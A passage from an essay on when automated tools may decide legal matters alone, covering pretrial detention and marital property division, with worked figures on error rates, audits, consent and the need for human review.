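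With these safeguards, the tool could reasonably decide the 20,000 documentary disputes alone. It would have to pass a case to a person if a party raised something the rules do not cover, such as a claim that the landlord forged the move-in report.

### Pretrial detention

Pretrial detention fails the checklist. A judge must weigh a person's liberty against the risk of a missed hearing or a new crime, and no rule specifies exactly how. If she wrongly jails a man for three weeks, he may lose his job and his flat, and a successful appeal will not give him back those weeks.

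An audit would not reveal the full error rate either, because nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The office therefore cannot reliably notice when its tool starts to detain the wrong people, and it has no sound error rate for deciding when to withdraw the tool. A court could learn more by releasing a few randomly chosen people who scored just above the cut-off, but many judges would refuse to do that where the predicted risk is violence.

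A defendant's consent does little to justify letting a tool decide alone. He would gladly agree to let software release him, but, as with sentencing, the victim and the public have not agreed. He might also accept a machine's decision only because the next hearing with a judge is four days away.

A more limited proposal is to let the tool release people but never detain them. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, 700 score 7 or below. Automatic release would spare all 700 the wait for a judge; 640 would come to court and 60 would miss their hearings. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they might do in the meantime, so a legislature would have to decide which charges qualify. It might include shoplifting and exclude domestic violence, even for people with the same score.

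Automatic release could also harm the 300 people who remain. Their judge would see only defendants whom the software had not released, and she might begin to treat that as a sign of danger, even though 160 of the 300 would come to court if she released them. To keep her judgment independent of the software, she should decide each case before she learns the score, and her list should include some low-scoring defendants too.

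### Dividing marital property

Dividing a couple's property is a moderate-risk case because a wrong result usually gives one spouse somewhat too much and the other too little. Kannai and colleagues recommend machine learning for this kind of task. The issues are known, such as what each spouse earned and who raised the children, but the law has no formula for combining them.

A small percentage error can still be a lot of money. Suppose the 13 possible results run from 20% to 80% in steps of five points. If the couple owns A$600,000, a mistake of one step costs one spouse A$30,000. The mistake may also be hard to reverse if the couple has already sold the house to carry out the decision.

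Split Up, an Australian system that predicts how courts divide property after divorce, learned only from cases that were solely about property, although experts told its developers that child welfare strongly influences the division. A tool trained only on such cases could be wrong for many of the couples who want to use it. It should at least refuse cases that also involve a dispute about children and send them to a person.

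Accuracy is hard to audit when specialists disagree, as the eight solicitors did in Split Up's third test case. The auditor can only check whether the tool's answer falls within the range specialists would defend. If five specialists would give the wife between 50% and 60%, an answer of 55% is acceptable and 75% is probably a serious error. Such an audit can catch extreme results, but it cannot show that 55% was right and 60% was wrong.

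The tool could still be useful if it proposed a division that took effect only when both spouses accepted it. They would then consent to a known result, which is safer than agreeing in advance to whatever the software decides. Zeleznikow notes that couples who negotiate can generally choose from more options than a judge has. For instance, one spouse might take the house and a smaller share of the savings.

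A person still needs to check that the agreement is fair. If the husband has hidden a bank account, the software will divide only the disclosed property, and the wife may accept 60% of a total that is far too small. She may also accept because she is afraid of him. A lawyer or court officer should speak to each spouse alone and check the financial documents before the division takes effect. If either spouse rejects the proposal, a judge should decide the case without seeing the software's figure, so that it does not become the starting point for the judge's own.
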